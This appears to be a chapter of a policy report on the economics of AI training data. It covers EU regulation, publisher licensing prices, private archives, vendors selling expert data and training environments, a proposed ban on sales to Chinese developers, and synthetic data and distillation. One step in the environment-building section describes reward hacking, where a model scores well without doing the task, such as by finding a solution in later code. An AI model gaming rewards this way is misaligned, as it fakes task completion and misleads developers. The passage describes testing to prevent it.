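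Market access has only partly changed foreign companies' behaviour so far. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the training summaries the Act requires, and both signed the Code of Practice. But the AI Accountability Lab found 20 summaries missing when enforcement began. Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it withheld some models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Companies can therefore respond to strict rules by leaving the market instead of changing how they train. Market access also gives the EU no leverage over a developer that wants no European customers, so it is a poor way to restrain a hostile state.

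EU regulation may work better for collecting money than for keeping data out of models. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a levy on the revenue companies earn in the EU from models trained on publicly available content, wherever the training took place. A regulator would need to know that revenue but would not have to check millions of opt-outs against a secret dataset. Owners of this content would lose their right to opt out under Article 4 and receive payment instead. They could still withhold works by putting them behind a paywall and selling licences.

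## Reserving private archives and platform data through licences

Some valuable data, such as hospital records and companies' internal files, was never on the open web. Other data was once openly available, such as Reddit's discussions, which developers copied freely for years before the company began charging for bulk access in 2023. To get such data now, a developer usually needs a licence, a contract in which the owner permits certain uses in return for payment. A licence can restrict more than copyright does, because the parties can agree to limit the use of bare facts, but it binds only those who sign it.

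### What a licence can restrict

A licence's field of use is the set of uses it permits. An owner may allow training, or only lookup, in which a trained model searches the material to answer a user's question. *The New York Times* allows Amazon to do both. The Associated Press's deal with Anthropic reportedly covers live election results in Claude, although Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) notes that neither company has confirmed it.

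HarperCollins sold a narrower right in 2024. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that an unnamed AI company would pay $5,000 per book, split evenly between author and publisher, to train on selected non-fiction for three years. Authors had to opt in, and the buyer agreed to limit word-for-word reproduction.

When a licence expires, the owner can require the developer to delete its copy of the archive, but this does not undo the training. Each batch of text slightly changes a huge number of parameters, later batches change the same parameters again, and no separate part of the model holds the archive. The only reliable way to remove the archive's influence is to retrain the model without it.

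Requiring deletion when a licence expires still restricts developers somewhat, because they replace their models often and can't train the next one on the deleted files. A developer may get around this by paraphrasing the archive before the deadline, or by having the old model write out what it learned. An owner who wants expiry to matter should therefore make the deletion clause cover derived text too, though breaches would be hard to detect.

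Only an exclusive licence keeps data from the buyer's rivals, and such licences are rare. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists 24 major data deals and marks only one ordinary content licence as exclusive, News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI. News Corp has since licensed its journalism to Meta, so any exclusivity was limited. Owners have good reason to avoid exclusivity, since they can sell the same data many times. OpenAI pays News Corp about $50 million a year and Meta pays up to that much, so a company that wanted sole rights would probably have to offer about $100 million a year.

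### What buyers have paid

Most licence prices are secret. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, found no disclosed price for 57 of 73 public deals. Many more deals are never announced. The prices below come mostly from press reports and company filings, and some are unconfirmed.

| Owner and buyer | Year | Material | Reported price |
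|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Google | 2024 | Posts and comments, for training and search | $60 million a year |
| News Corp, OpenAI | 2024 | News archive and current articles | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits |
| HarperCollins, unnamed buyer | 2024 | Selected non-fiction books | $5,000 per book for three years |
| Wiley, several AI companies | 2024 | Scientific texts | $23 million |
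| *New York Times*, Amazon | 2025 | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year |
| News Corp, Meta | 2026 | News archive and current articles | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| *Times of India* publisher, OpenAI | 2026 | News | About $5 million a year |

Enough is known about two of these deals to estimate a price per token. In a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, Reddit counted more than 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023. If we assume an average of 50 tokens per item, the archive holds about 850 billion tokens. Google may care more about new material. Reddit reported 8.7 million new posts and comments a day in 2023, or about 160 billion tokens a year. For books, the table uses the earlier estimates of 100,000 tokens per book and $20 to buy and scan a copy.

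| What the money buys | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| A year's access to Reddit, counting the whole archive | $71 |
| A year's access to Reddit, counting only new text | $380 |
| A printed book, bought and scanned | $200 |
| A HarperCollins book, licensed for three years | $50,000 |

The HarperCollins licence costs 250 times as much as scanning a printed copy of the same book. The difference is mainly the price of the owner's consent, and it could collapse if appeals courts agree with Judge Alsup that a developer who buys a copy can train on it without a licence.

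The volume of text also doesn't easily explain Reddit's price. Losing 850 billion tokens from a dataset of 15 trillion would delay a developer by about two weeks, according to the earlier scaling-law method. Google is probably paying for live access and for opinions and advice that people don't write down elsewhere.

Buyers increasingly want current material that their AI products can look up. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is fading from these agreements. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) says that the collective licence Yahoo joined in November 2026 bases payment on how much content an AI product uses, how it uses it, and whether it credits the publisher. Some deals still use flat fees. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies,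 2026) quotes an executive at the magazine publisher People Inc. describing its Meta contract as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal".

### BloombergGPT, a private archive overtaken

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg tested the value of training on a private archive. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model trained on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from Bloomberg's 363-billion-token financial collection. That collection was only partly private. About 82 percent came from a crawl of finance-related websites, and part of the rest was company filings that anyone can read. Bloomberg's own journalists and analysts had written only about 1.4 percent of the collection.

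BloombergGPT beat three older general models on four of five public financial tests. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the BloombergGPT paper appeared. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the same five tasks that summer in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*

| Task | Best of three older general models | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
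| Questions about company earnings | 36 | 43 | 76 |
| Sentiment in financial news and microblogs | 53 | 75 | 88 |
| Sentiment in news sentences | 50 | 51 | 86 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 79 | 82 | 86 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 57 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task compared except finding names. The comparison was not controlled, because GPT-4 almost certainly used far more computing power and may have seen some of the public test questions in training. Li and colleagues also could not run GPT-4 on Bloomberg's internal tests, where BloombergGPT led the older models by much more, averaging 62 on the sentiment tasks against 36 for the best of them. The archive might well have improved a model of GPT-4's size too, but it was worth less to Bloomberg than the gain from a better general model, which any competitor could pay to use.

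Small models trained on labelled examples of a single task sometimes beat both, so a modest set of good labels can be more useful for a narrow task than a very large archive. One such model scored 95 on the gold headlines, and a simple statistical model trained on similar agreements scored 83 at finding names.

*FinGPT* (2023), which describes an open alternative, points out that financial models also go out of date quickly and are costly to retrain. Bloomberg's customers pay for prices and news as they arrive, and GPT-4's success on old documents did not replace that service.

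### Where private data still wins

Results from 2025 look better for owners of behavioural data that nobody publishes. Waxler and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict the next event in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis. The training data covered the histories of 118 million patients, from hospitals that run software from the US company Epic. Across 78 tasks, the models generally matched or beat systems built for each task, and kept improving with scale.

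In May 2025 the payments company Stripe reported a larger jump from a model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Criminals often test stolen card numbers with small purchases, and the model raised Stripe's detection of such attacks on large merchants from 59 to 97 percent. That September the code editor Cursor retrained its autocomplete model on users' responses to its suggestions. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

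All three results come from organisations with an interest in the product, and none compares the model with a frontier general model given the same information. They also don't show that one company controls the whole supply of such data, since card networks hold payment records too. But a developer could not get these patient histories or payments by crawling more of the web, whereas most of the facts in Bloomberg's archive appeared elsewhere.

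### When data protects a firm

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2020) explain in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* why most firms overestimate the protection they get from data. Data protects a firm only if it adds a lot to the product, more of it keeps helping, and rivals cannot buy equivalent data or copy the improvements it makes possible. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits within days, so a maker with years of records has little advantage over a newcomer. Driver-assistance systems keep benefiting from more data because rare situations matter and each improvement in accuracy is valuable.

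Hagiu and Wright argue that data which goes out of date quickly gives an incumbent less protection, because a newcomer does not have to match years of accumulated records. The case for flows, that rapid ageing gives an owner lasting power because buyers must keep coming back, holds only for buyers that cannot generate the data themselves. A new payments company starts collecting current transactions as soon as it has customers, so Stripe's old records don't keep it out for long. An AI company without a payments business would have to keep buying new data.

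Reddit's prospectus predicted that developers would keep returning because its content grows every day. That prediction is now being tested. Reddit's first contracts were worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media's *Reddit*, so they should run out by early 2027. In July 2026 the company announced no new data deals, and its shares fell 21 percent in a day, as The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports. Talks with its partners continue. Google already has the old posts, so Reddit's bargaining power depends on how much chatbot developers need the new ones. Reddit also needs the developers, because it wants their chatbots to send users to its site.

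Data owners have less control when developers train models on regular updates than when models look the data up live, and guywj expects that control to weaken further as general models need less specialisation. guywj also describes a newer kind of private data, the records an AI agent produces while working inside a company. These records show where the agent failed and how employees corrected it, which is information developers need for their next model. A company that lets the developer train on them by default gives away a continuing supply of data it could have sold.

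### Whether licences favour incumbents

Large AI companies can easily afford the reported prices. Paying Reddit, News Corp, *The New York Times*, Axel Springer and Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) what each receives from one buyer would cost about $160 million a year. That is less than a day's revenue for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, but more than most start-ups could pay. OpenAI accounts for 24 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues found. Small publishers also struggle to get deals. The Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* reports that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher.

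Reserving this material probably harms newcomers' products more than their models' general capability. Models trained only on open text do reasonably well without any of these archives, but an assistant that cannot show today's news is at a clear disadvantage. Collective licences with usage-based fees would help, because a start-up with few users would pay little. Exclusive licences would make the problem worse, and competition authorities have more reason to worry about them for live feeds than for old archives.

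Platforms that develop their own models have a more durable advantage because they don't have to buy their users' data. Jia and colleagues describe Google, Meta, X and other companies changing their terms of service to allow wider reuse of what users post. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned that such changes may be deceptive. Users have little power to refuse, and rivals usually cannot buy the private data at any price. Forcing platforms to share it would help competitors but would also expose people's messages and habits to more companies.

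## Restricting expert-made data, human ratings and training environments

AI developers pay people to make data specifically for post-training. Most of it never appears on the web, so crawlers can't copy it. A fairly small group of vendors, mostly American, recruits specialists and sells their work to AI companies. Some US politicians and researchers now want to stop these vendors from supplying Chinese developers.

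### What the vendors sell

The best-known vendors are Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake, Turing and Scale AI. They sell four main kinds of data, including preference data (human rankings of answers).

- Expert solutions are full answers by a doctor, lawyer or programmer, often with the reasoning written out, for the model to imitate.
- Rubrics are checklists for grading work that has no single right answer. A rubric for a legal memo might award points for citing the correct statute and deduct some for missing a deadline.
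- Training environments combine simulated software with a set of tasks. Each task has a prompt and a verifier, the program or model that scores the attempt.

### One environment, from order to training

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies, half by call and half in writing. Their account shows how a typical order for a training environment works. Suppose a developer wants its model to handle requests in an office chat program like Slack.

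1. The developer tests its model, finds the office tasks it fails, and orders practice material for them.
2. Engineers build a working copy of the chat program and fill it with invented staff, messages and files. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put a convincing copy of Slack at around $300,000.
3. Specialists write tasks, usually at $200 to $2,000 each. One task might be to find every order that a customer changed and correct the totals in a spreadsheet. The verifier compares the result with a reference copy.
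4. Testers look for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. In a coding environment, for example, the model may find the solution in a later version of the code. Making a verifier robust takes many rounds.
5. The vendor adjusts the difficulty. Buyers want the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.
6. The developer runs reinforcement learning. The algorithm compares attempts at the same task and makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing, so the developer may drop a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

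With 500 tasks at $1,000 each, this environment would cost $800,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, which would raise the price to between $3.2 million and $4 million. Training would add about $1.2 million, based on an estimate by Mechanize, an environment company, that each task uses $2,400 of computation. A cheap but faulty task can therefore waste more money on computation than it saves on the purchase price.

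### How much China buys

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. 黄 (2026) reports in *本周AI项目推荐* that Handshake estimates several leading AI companies each spend nearly $1 billion a year on human-made data. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. These sums are still small compared with spending on chips. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

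In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) makes a detailed case for banning sales to Chinese developers. He draws on the Epoch AI interviews and on Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. For Chinese spending, he relies on recent press reports, which EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces to Forbes. Several of his figures are less well supported than his article suggests.

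| Dagher's claim | Where it comes from | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese developers spend over $500 million a year with US data companies | Two entrepreneurs told Forbes that executives at Tencent and ByteDance had given them the estimate | Second-hand; Forbes wrote "about" $500 million and included all data labelling |
| Four US companies have more than 75 percent of the market | "One industry count", which Dagher does not name | Unclear which products it covers |
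| Exclusive environments cost four to five times as much | Two founders interviewed by Barber and Denain | A rule of thumb, not sales records |
| A good copy of Slack costs around $300,000 | One person interviewed by Barber and Denain | A single opinion |
| Keeping quality high while growing is the "number one bottleneck" | One founder interviewed by Barber and Denain | Dagher presents it as Epoch AI's conclusion, though other interviewees broadly agreed |
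| Surge's environments greatly improved two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 | Kourabi and Patel | They state it as a belief |

The $500 million estimate is hard to reconcile with the reported figures for individual vendors. Mercor's chief executive says Chinese clients bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) cites a New York Post report that one vendor gets about 2 percent of its revenue from Chinese clients. At those rates, a vendor with $1 billion in revenue would earn at most $20 million from China. Either a few other vendors sell far more there, or the estimate is too high.

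There is better evidence that the trade exists. The newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors in connection with Chinese AI work, and EconoTimes reports that data ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold coding environments to Alibaba. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee (November 2026) also found that American firms were helping to supply the data behind Chinese models.

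The market-share figure, even if correct, doesn't show that buyers are stuck with the leading vendors. Scale AI's revenue exceeded $1.4 billion in 2024, but after Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025, several developers mostly stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they ordered. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 start-ups selling environments. One newer vendor, AfterQuery, was worth $300 million in April 2026 and a reported $3.2 billion by September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*.

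Dagher also reads the high price of exclusivity as a sign of how much advantage the data gives. But if the vendor could otherwise have sold the environment to four or five developers, the higher price merely replaces the income it gives up by selling to only one.

### What can replace each kind of data

Preference data is the easiest to replace. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google trained models to write summaries, using either human ratings or ratings by another language model. Human judges then compared each model's summaries with those of a model without this training. They preferred the model trained on human ratings 73 percent of the time and the one trained on AI ratings 71 percent of the time. In a separate test of harmlessness, the model trained on AI ratings gave harmless answers 88 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the model trained on human ratings. A developer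 needs a capable model to do the rating, but capable open-weight models are now easy to get. Human ratings still matter for learning what a product's users like, but the developer of a popular product can collect them from those users without a vendor.

Automatic checking has greatly reduced the need for expert solutions in mathematics, though human-made examples are still useful. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 models describes R1-Zero, which started as a base model and learned to reason without any worked solutions by practising on problems whose final answers a program could check. Its score on a US high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained the main R1 model on a few thousand readable examples.

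Developers can build coding environments from public code. Kourabi and Patel describe a process that starts with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from 30,000 freely licensed projects. A language model works out how to install each project. The process keeps a task only if the change makes some of the project's failing tests pass without breaking any others. Only 21,336 tasks remain, under 5 percent, but nearly all the work is automated. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many from a vendor at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost roughly $5 million to $49 million.

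Researchers at Agentica and Together AI showed in 2025 that training on openly available tasks can improve a model a good deal. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 4,500 coding tasks using only reinforcement learning. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 23 to 42 percent. Prime Intellect, a US start-up, now runs a public hub where anyone can share environments. Two of its staff discuss the hub in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*.

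Training tasks for professional work are harder to replace because there is no public archive of finished tasks with tests attached. In September 2026 Mercor reported training a much larger Qwen model on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. On 480 separate tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. At ordinary prices the training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Mercor sells such tasks and did not compare them with a cheaper set, so model-written tasks might have worked as well. Even so, few other published studies measure how much expert-made tasks add.

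### Quality, know-how and the need for new tasks

A developer that makes its own data still has to make it well, and even widely used tasks can be faulty. OpenAI checked 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, found serious problems in 59.4 percent and stopped using the test, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole test is probably lower. But faulty tasks do more damage in training than in a test, because a model rewarded for bad work learns to repeat it.

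Much of the vendors' expertise is in managing people. Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days each building simulated firms for one set of tests. One founder told Barber and Denain that specialists are easier to recruit than to manage. A manager has to keep them motivated, check their answers and make sure they aren't pasting in a chatbot's work.

Other companies can learn these skills, though. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, and one founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies generally were doing substantially more of this work themselves. Staff also take their know-how with them when they change jobs. The founder of UniPat, a Chinese vendor, previously worked on model training and training data for Alibaba's Qwen models.

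How long a restriction matters depends on which parts of an environment developers must keep replacing. Kourabi and Patel report that developers buy a simulated copy of a website once, reuse it for later models, and keep records of earlier attempts as training material. Tasks need replacing more often, because a model stops learning from those it has mastered. Under a ban, Chinese developers would keep the environments they already had and could write new tasks for them. The ban would therefore affect them slowly, and mostly in kinds of work for which they had not yet bought an environment.

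### Ways around a ban

A US ban would not directly bind foreign vendors. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that Appen, an Australian company, already serves Chinese model developers. Some American vendors hire programmers overseas to copy websites, and Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor, a US vendor, intends to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese clients. A ban would need to cover US companies' foreign offices and subsidiaries, and Appen could still take the business.

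Contractors are another way around a ban on selling data, because a lawyer who has written rubrics for an American vendor can still write similar ones for a Chinese vendor. A confidentiality agreement may protect the original rubrics, but the lawyer will still know how to write new ones. The large vendors each use tens of thousands of contractors, so many people have some of this knowledge.

Standard products are the easiest to resell. EconoTimes notes that vendors may reuse environments for several customers and offer the same ready-made dataset to many buyers. A middleman in a third country could buy such a dataset and pass it on. Custom work is harder to route through a middleman because the vendor needs to know where the customer's model fails. Huxiu describes grey-market practices among Chinese data companies, such as passing off model-written data as experts' work, so a developer that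 relies on middlemen may not get what it pays for.

Data can also leak without a sale. In spring 2026, hackers broke into Mercor through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, free software that many companies use to connect to AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the breach. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), and Huxiu puts the amount taken at 4 terabytes. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

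The evidence is stronger for the loss of personal data than for the loss of training secrets. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) records at least seven class actions against Mercor over exposed information about its contractors, including biometric data and screenshots. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the hackers may also have obtained developers' training methods. None of these accounts shows that a rival trained on the stolen files. Still, vendors that serve several leading developers are attractive targets, and a ban would make their files more valuable to anyone it cut off.

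### Why this trade is easier to police than the web

A data vendor usually knows who its customers are, or could find out, whereas a website cannot reliably identify its visitors. The vendor has only a few customers, discusses the work with them in detail, and signs contracts that are often worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more each quarter. Dagher proposes that the Justice Department extend its rule on transfers of personal data to cover these vendors' sales. He expects contractors to help with enforcement, because existing law allows whistleblowers to receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties they help to recover.

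Small start-ups are the weak point in enforcement. Most environment companies have fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers, so they have little capacity to check who ultimately uses their data. Mathematics tasks are also hard to restrict because they are easy to make and send as files. Enforcement would probably work best on large vendors' custom environments, which are also the hardest products to replace.

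Customers could impose some limits without a new law. Several developers left Scale within months because of its ties to Meta, and they could also refuse to buy from vendors that work for Chinese rivals. The US government is a customer too, and Representative Michael McCaul has warned vendors to stop working for China if they want federal contracts. According to a post on Scale's website, *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), the company already refuses Chinese customers. Scale competes with Mercor and would benefit if other vendors had to follow the same policy.

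### A Chinese data industry

The main objection to a ban is that it would help Chinese vendors grow. Dagher argues that these vendors are far behind, quoting Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited leading Chinese AI companies in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry". But Lambert also found that the companies built their own reinforcement learning data instead of buying it (bayesiansapien, 2026, *Lambert*). *The data industry is still immature* (tomwong001) attributes this to the poor quality of vendors' data, and notes that ByteDance and Alibaba have in-house annotation teams. A ban would have less effect on a company that makes most of its own data.

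The Chinese market has changed quickly since then. UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly raising about $300 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba leading the round. ByteDance used to rely on its own data but now buys data on a large scale, according to Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026). Buyers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430) for one record of a user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a workplace task. They have also begun to run ablations on what they buy and to blacklist vendors of poor data.

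All this happened without a US ban, which weakens the objection. A ban would speed up an industry that Chinese investors are already building by sending it customers that now buy from American suppliers. In the meantime, Chinese developers would have to use less reliable suppliers or put more of their own staff and computing power into making data.

Huxiu estimates that the Chinese data boom is six months to a year behind the American one. If the quality of Chinese data lags by about as much, a ban might delay Chinese developers by some months in office and professional work, and hardly at all in mathematics or preference ratings. This is a guess, since nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without American vendors' data.

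Limits on chips make the effect of these restrictions harder to predict. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5 percent as much computation for post-training as for pretraining. A developer with little computing power to spare can't use many environments, so losing access to some may not set it back much. But it also has less computation to waste on faulty tasks, which makes reliable ones more valuable to it.

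If Mercor's figure of under 1 percent is typical, a ban would cost the large vendors few sales. If the $500 million estimate is right, some vendors must depend on China much more heavily, and a ban would hurt them badly. A start-up with three customers might not survive losing one. A ban could leave more of the market to the large vendors, which would make the ban easier to enforce but also raise prices for American developers.

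## How far model-written data replaces human data

A developer who loses access to a website, an archive or a data vendor can have a language model write training data instead. This synthetic data works best when the model starts from something reliable, such as a source document or a set of correct answers.

### Four ways to make synthetic data

In rephrasing, the developer prompts a model to rewrite a document the developer already has, for example as an encyclopedia article, a list of questions and answers, or a mathematics problem with a worked solution. The developer discards faulty results, mixes the rest with ordinary text and pretrains on the mixture. Since the information comes from the document, the rewriting model can be small.

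A model can also write textbooks and exercises from a prompt, without a document to rewrite. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model outlines based on web pages. The model wrote chapters of about 450 tokens for various audiences, often with exercises. The factual claims in such chapters come from the model's memory and include its mistakes.

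When correct answers are known, a developer can sample many solutions and keep only those that pass an automatic check. *SCALE* (2025) generated reasoning for a set of mathematics problems and dropped every solution with the wrong final answer, which left 800 examples.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student may imitate only the teacher's answers, or also its reasoning traces, the step-by-step working it writes before answering. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher guides it through them, so the student learns from its own mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls on-policy distillation the dominant variant for reasoning models. It usually requires the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token. Anyone can read these from an open-weight model, but a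 company that sells access through an API, which lets other programs query the model, can hide them.

### How much text rephrasing replaces

The most striking results are for training speed. Kang's team trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large datasets, models trained on one third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, reports a 7.7-fold speed-up for an 8-billion-parameter model. Both comparisons used web text with little or no quality filtering, so some of the gain probably came from cleaning up that text. The developers also had plenty of text to train on.

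Rephrasing can partly make up for a shortage of real text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had only 200 million tokens of web text to train a 300-million-parameter model, so they had another model write up to 32 versions of each document. Adding these versions to the training data helped as much as having 1.48 times the real text, and further versions seemed unlikely to help much. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the factor to 1.64, and inserting explanations between parts of the original raised it to 1.80.

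Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, obtained a larger gain. They gave each model a tenth of the text that would make best use of its training compute. They trained the rewriting models to stay faithful to the source and to focus on what the student model had not yet learned. The table shows results for a 2-billion-parameter student on nine tests of knowledge, language and common sense.

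| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of web text, repeated | 54.5% |
| The same 4 billion, plus rewritten versions | 58.6% |
| 70 billion tokens of distinct web text | 57.8% |

By Yu and Xiong's measure, rewriting was worth 3.4 times as much text as repetition alone. They caution that the comparison with distinct text is not like for like. The rewriting models had also already been trained on far more than 4 billion tokens, so the student model benefited indirectly from text it was not trained on.

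In the earlier example, a developer left with a hundredth of its 15 trillion tokens lagged by about 18 months if it relied on repetition alone. Applying Kim's factors reduces the lag to 12 to 14 months, and applying Yu and Xiong's reduces it to between five and six. This is a rough extrapolation from much smaller models, and Kang's fitted curves suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text.

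### What rephrasing costs

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared formats and models for rewriting web text, then produced 486 billion tokens of rephrased text. This took about 14,700 hours of computation on H100 chips. At an illustrative $3 an hour, that would cost $44,000, or about 9 cents per million tokens, compared with $200 for scanned books by the earlier estimates.

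A developer doesn't need a frontier model to rewrite training text. Niklaus's team found little benefit from using rewriting models larger than about 1 billion parameters, even when the model trained on the rewritten text had 6.2 billion. But the developer still needs some ordinary text. In all four formats the team tried, models trained only on rewritten text scored lower than models trained on an even mixture of rewritten and ordinary text. For tutorials, the combined score on 12 tests was 12.3 without ordinary text and 14.3 with it.

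Large models now use synthetic data too. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee's Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token mix. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion of the tokens in that mix, mostly by rephrasing web pages. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, including synthetic data made partly with stronger open models from other developers. Neither report isolates the effect of the synthetic data.

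The most extreme test used almost no real text. In *It's All Training* (2026), the French company PleIAs and its partners turned about 58,000 Wikipedia articles into SYNTH, a dataset of nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH needed no separate post-training. It beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents by 11 to 17 points, even after those models had some post-training.

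That comparison may favour SYNTH because its training examples look much like test questions. In a comparison of eight datasets by Niklaus's team, SYNTH scored 10.0 and the best web corpus scored 13.8. Only a deliberately low-quality selection of web pages scored lower than SYNTH.

### Distillation in post-training

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The other was trained to imitate about 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning.

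| Model | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled model did better on every test and came fairly close to its teacher. But a better reinforcement-learning recipe can change the ranking. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a later model, trained from the same base without a teacher, that averaged 93.6 percent on reasoning tests, compared with 91.4 percent for the model distilled from R1. A developer cut off from every teacher can therefore still reach this level, but needs a good recipe and much more computation.

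A small number of model-written examples can be enough to raise a model's math scores substantially. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,000 questions, removed those that two Qwen models could already answer, and chose 1,000 hard and varied ones. Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning for each. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its score on AIME, a math contest, from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. Adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop made it reason for longer and raised the score to 56.7 percent. Gemini scored 60.0 percent, a difference of one problem on the 30-problem contest.

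Only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 solutions were correct, and training on all 59,000 was not substantially better. The student probably learned working habits, such as checking its steps, more than new mathematics. *LIMO* (2025) reached 57.1 percent on AIME with 817 examples and attributes this to mathematical knowledge the model already had from pretraining.

Model-written reasoning traces are cheap. R1 generated about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of mathematics contests. At that length and an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 1,000 traces would cost about $90 and 800,000 would cost about $70,000. Data vendors usually charge at least $200 to write one task for a training environment.

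Newer teachers also help weak students, but the gain can be small on harder problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 52 to 55 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone. On a harder mathematics test, the traces raised the score only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent.

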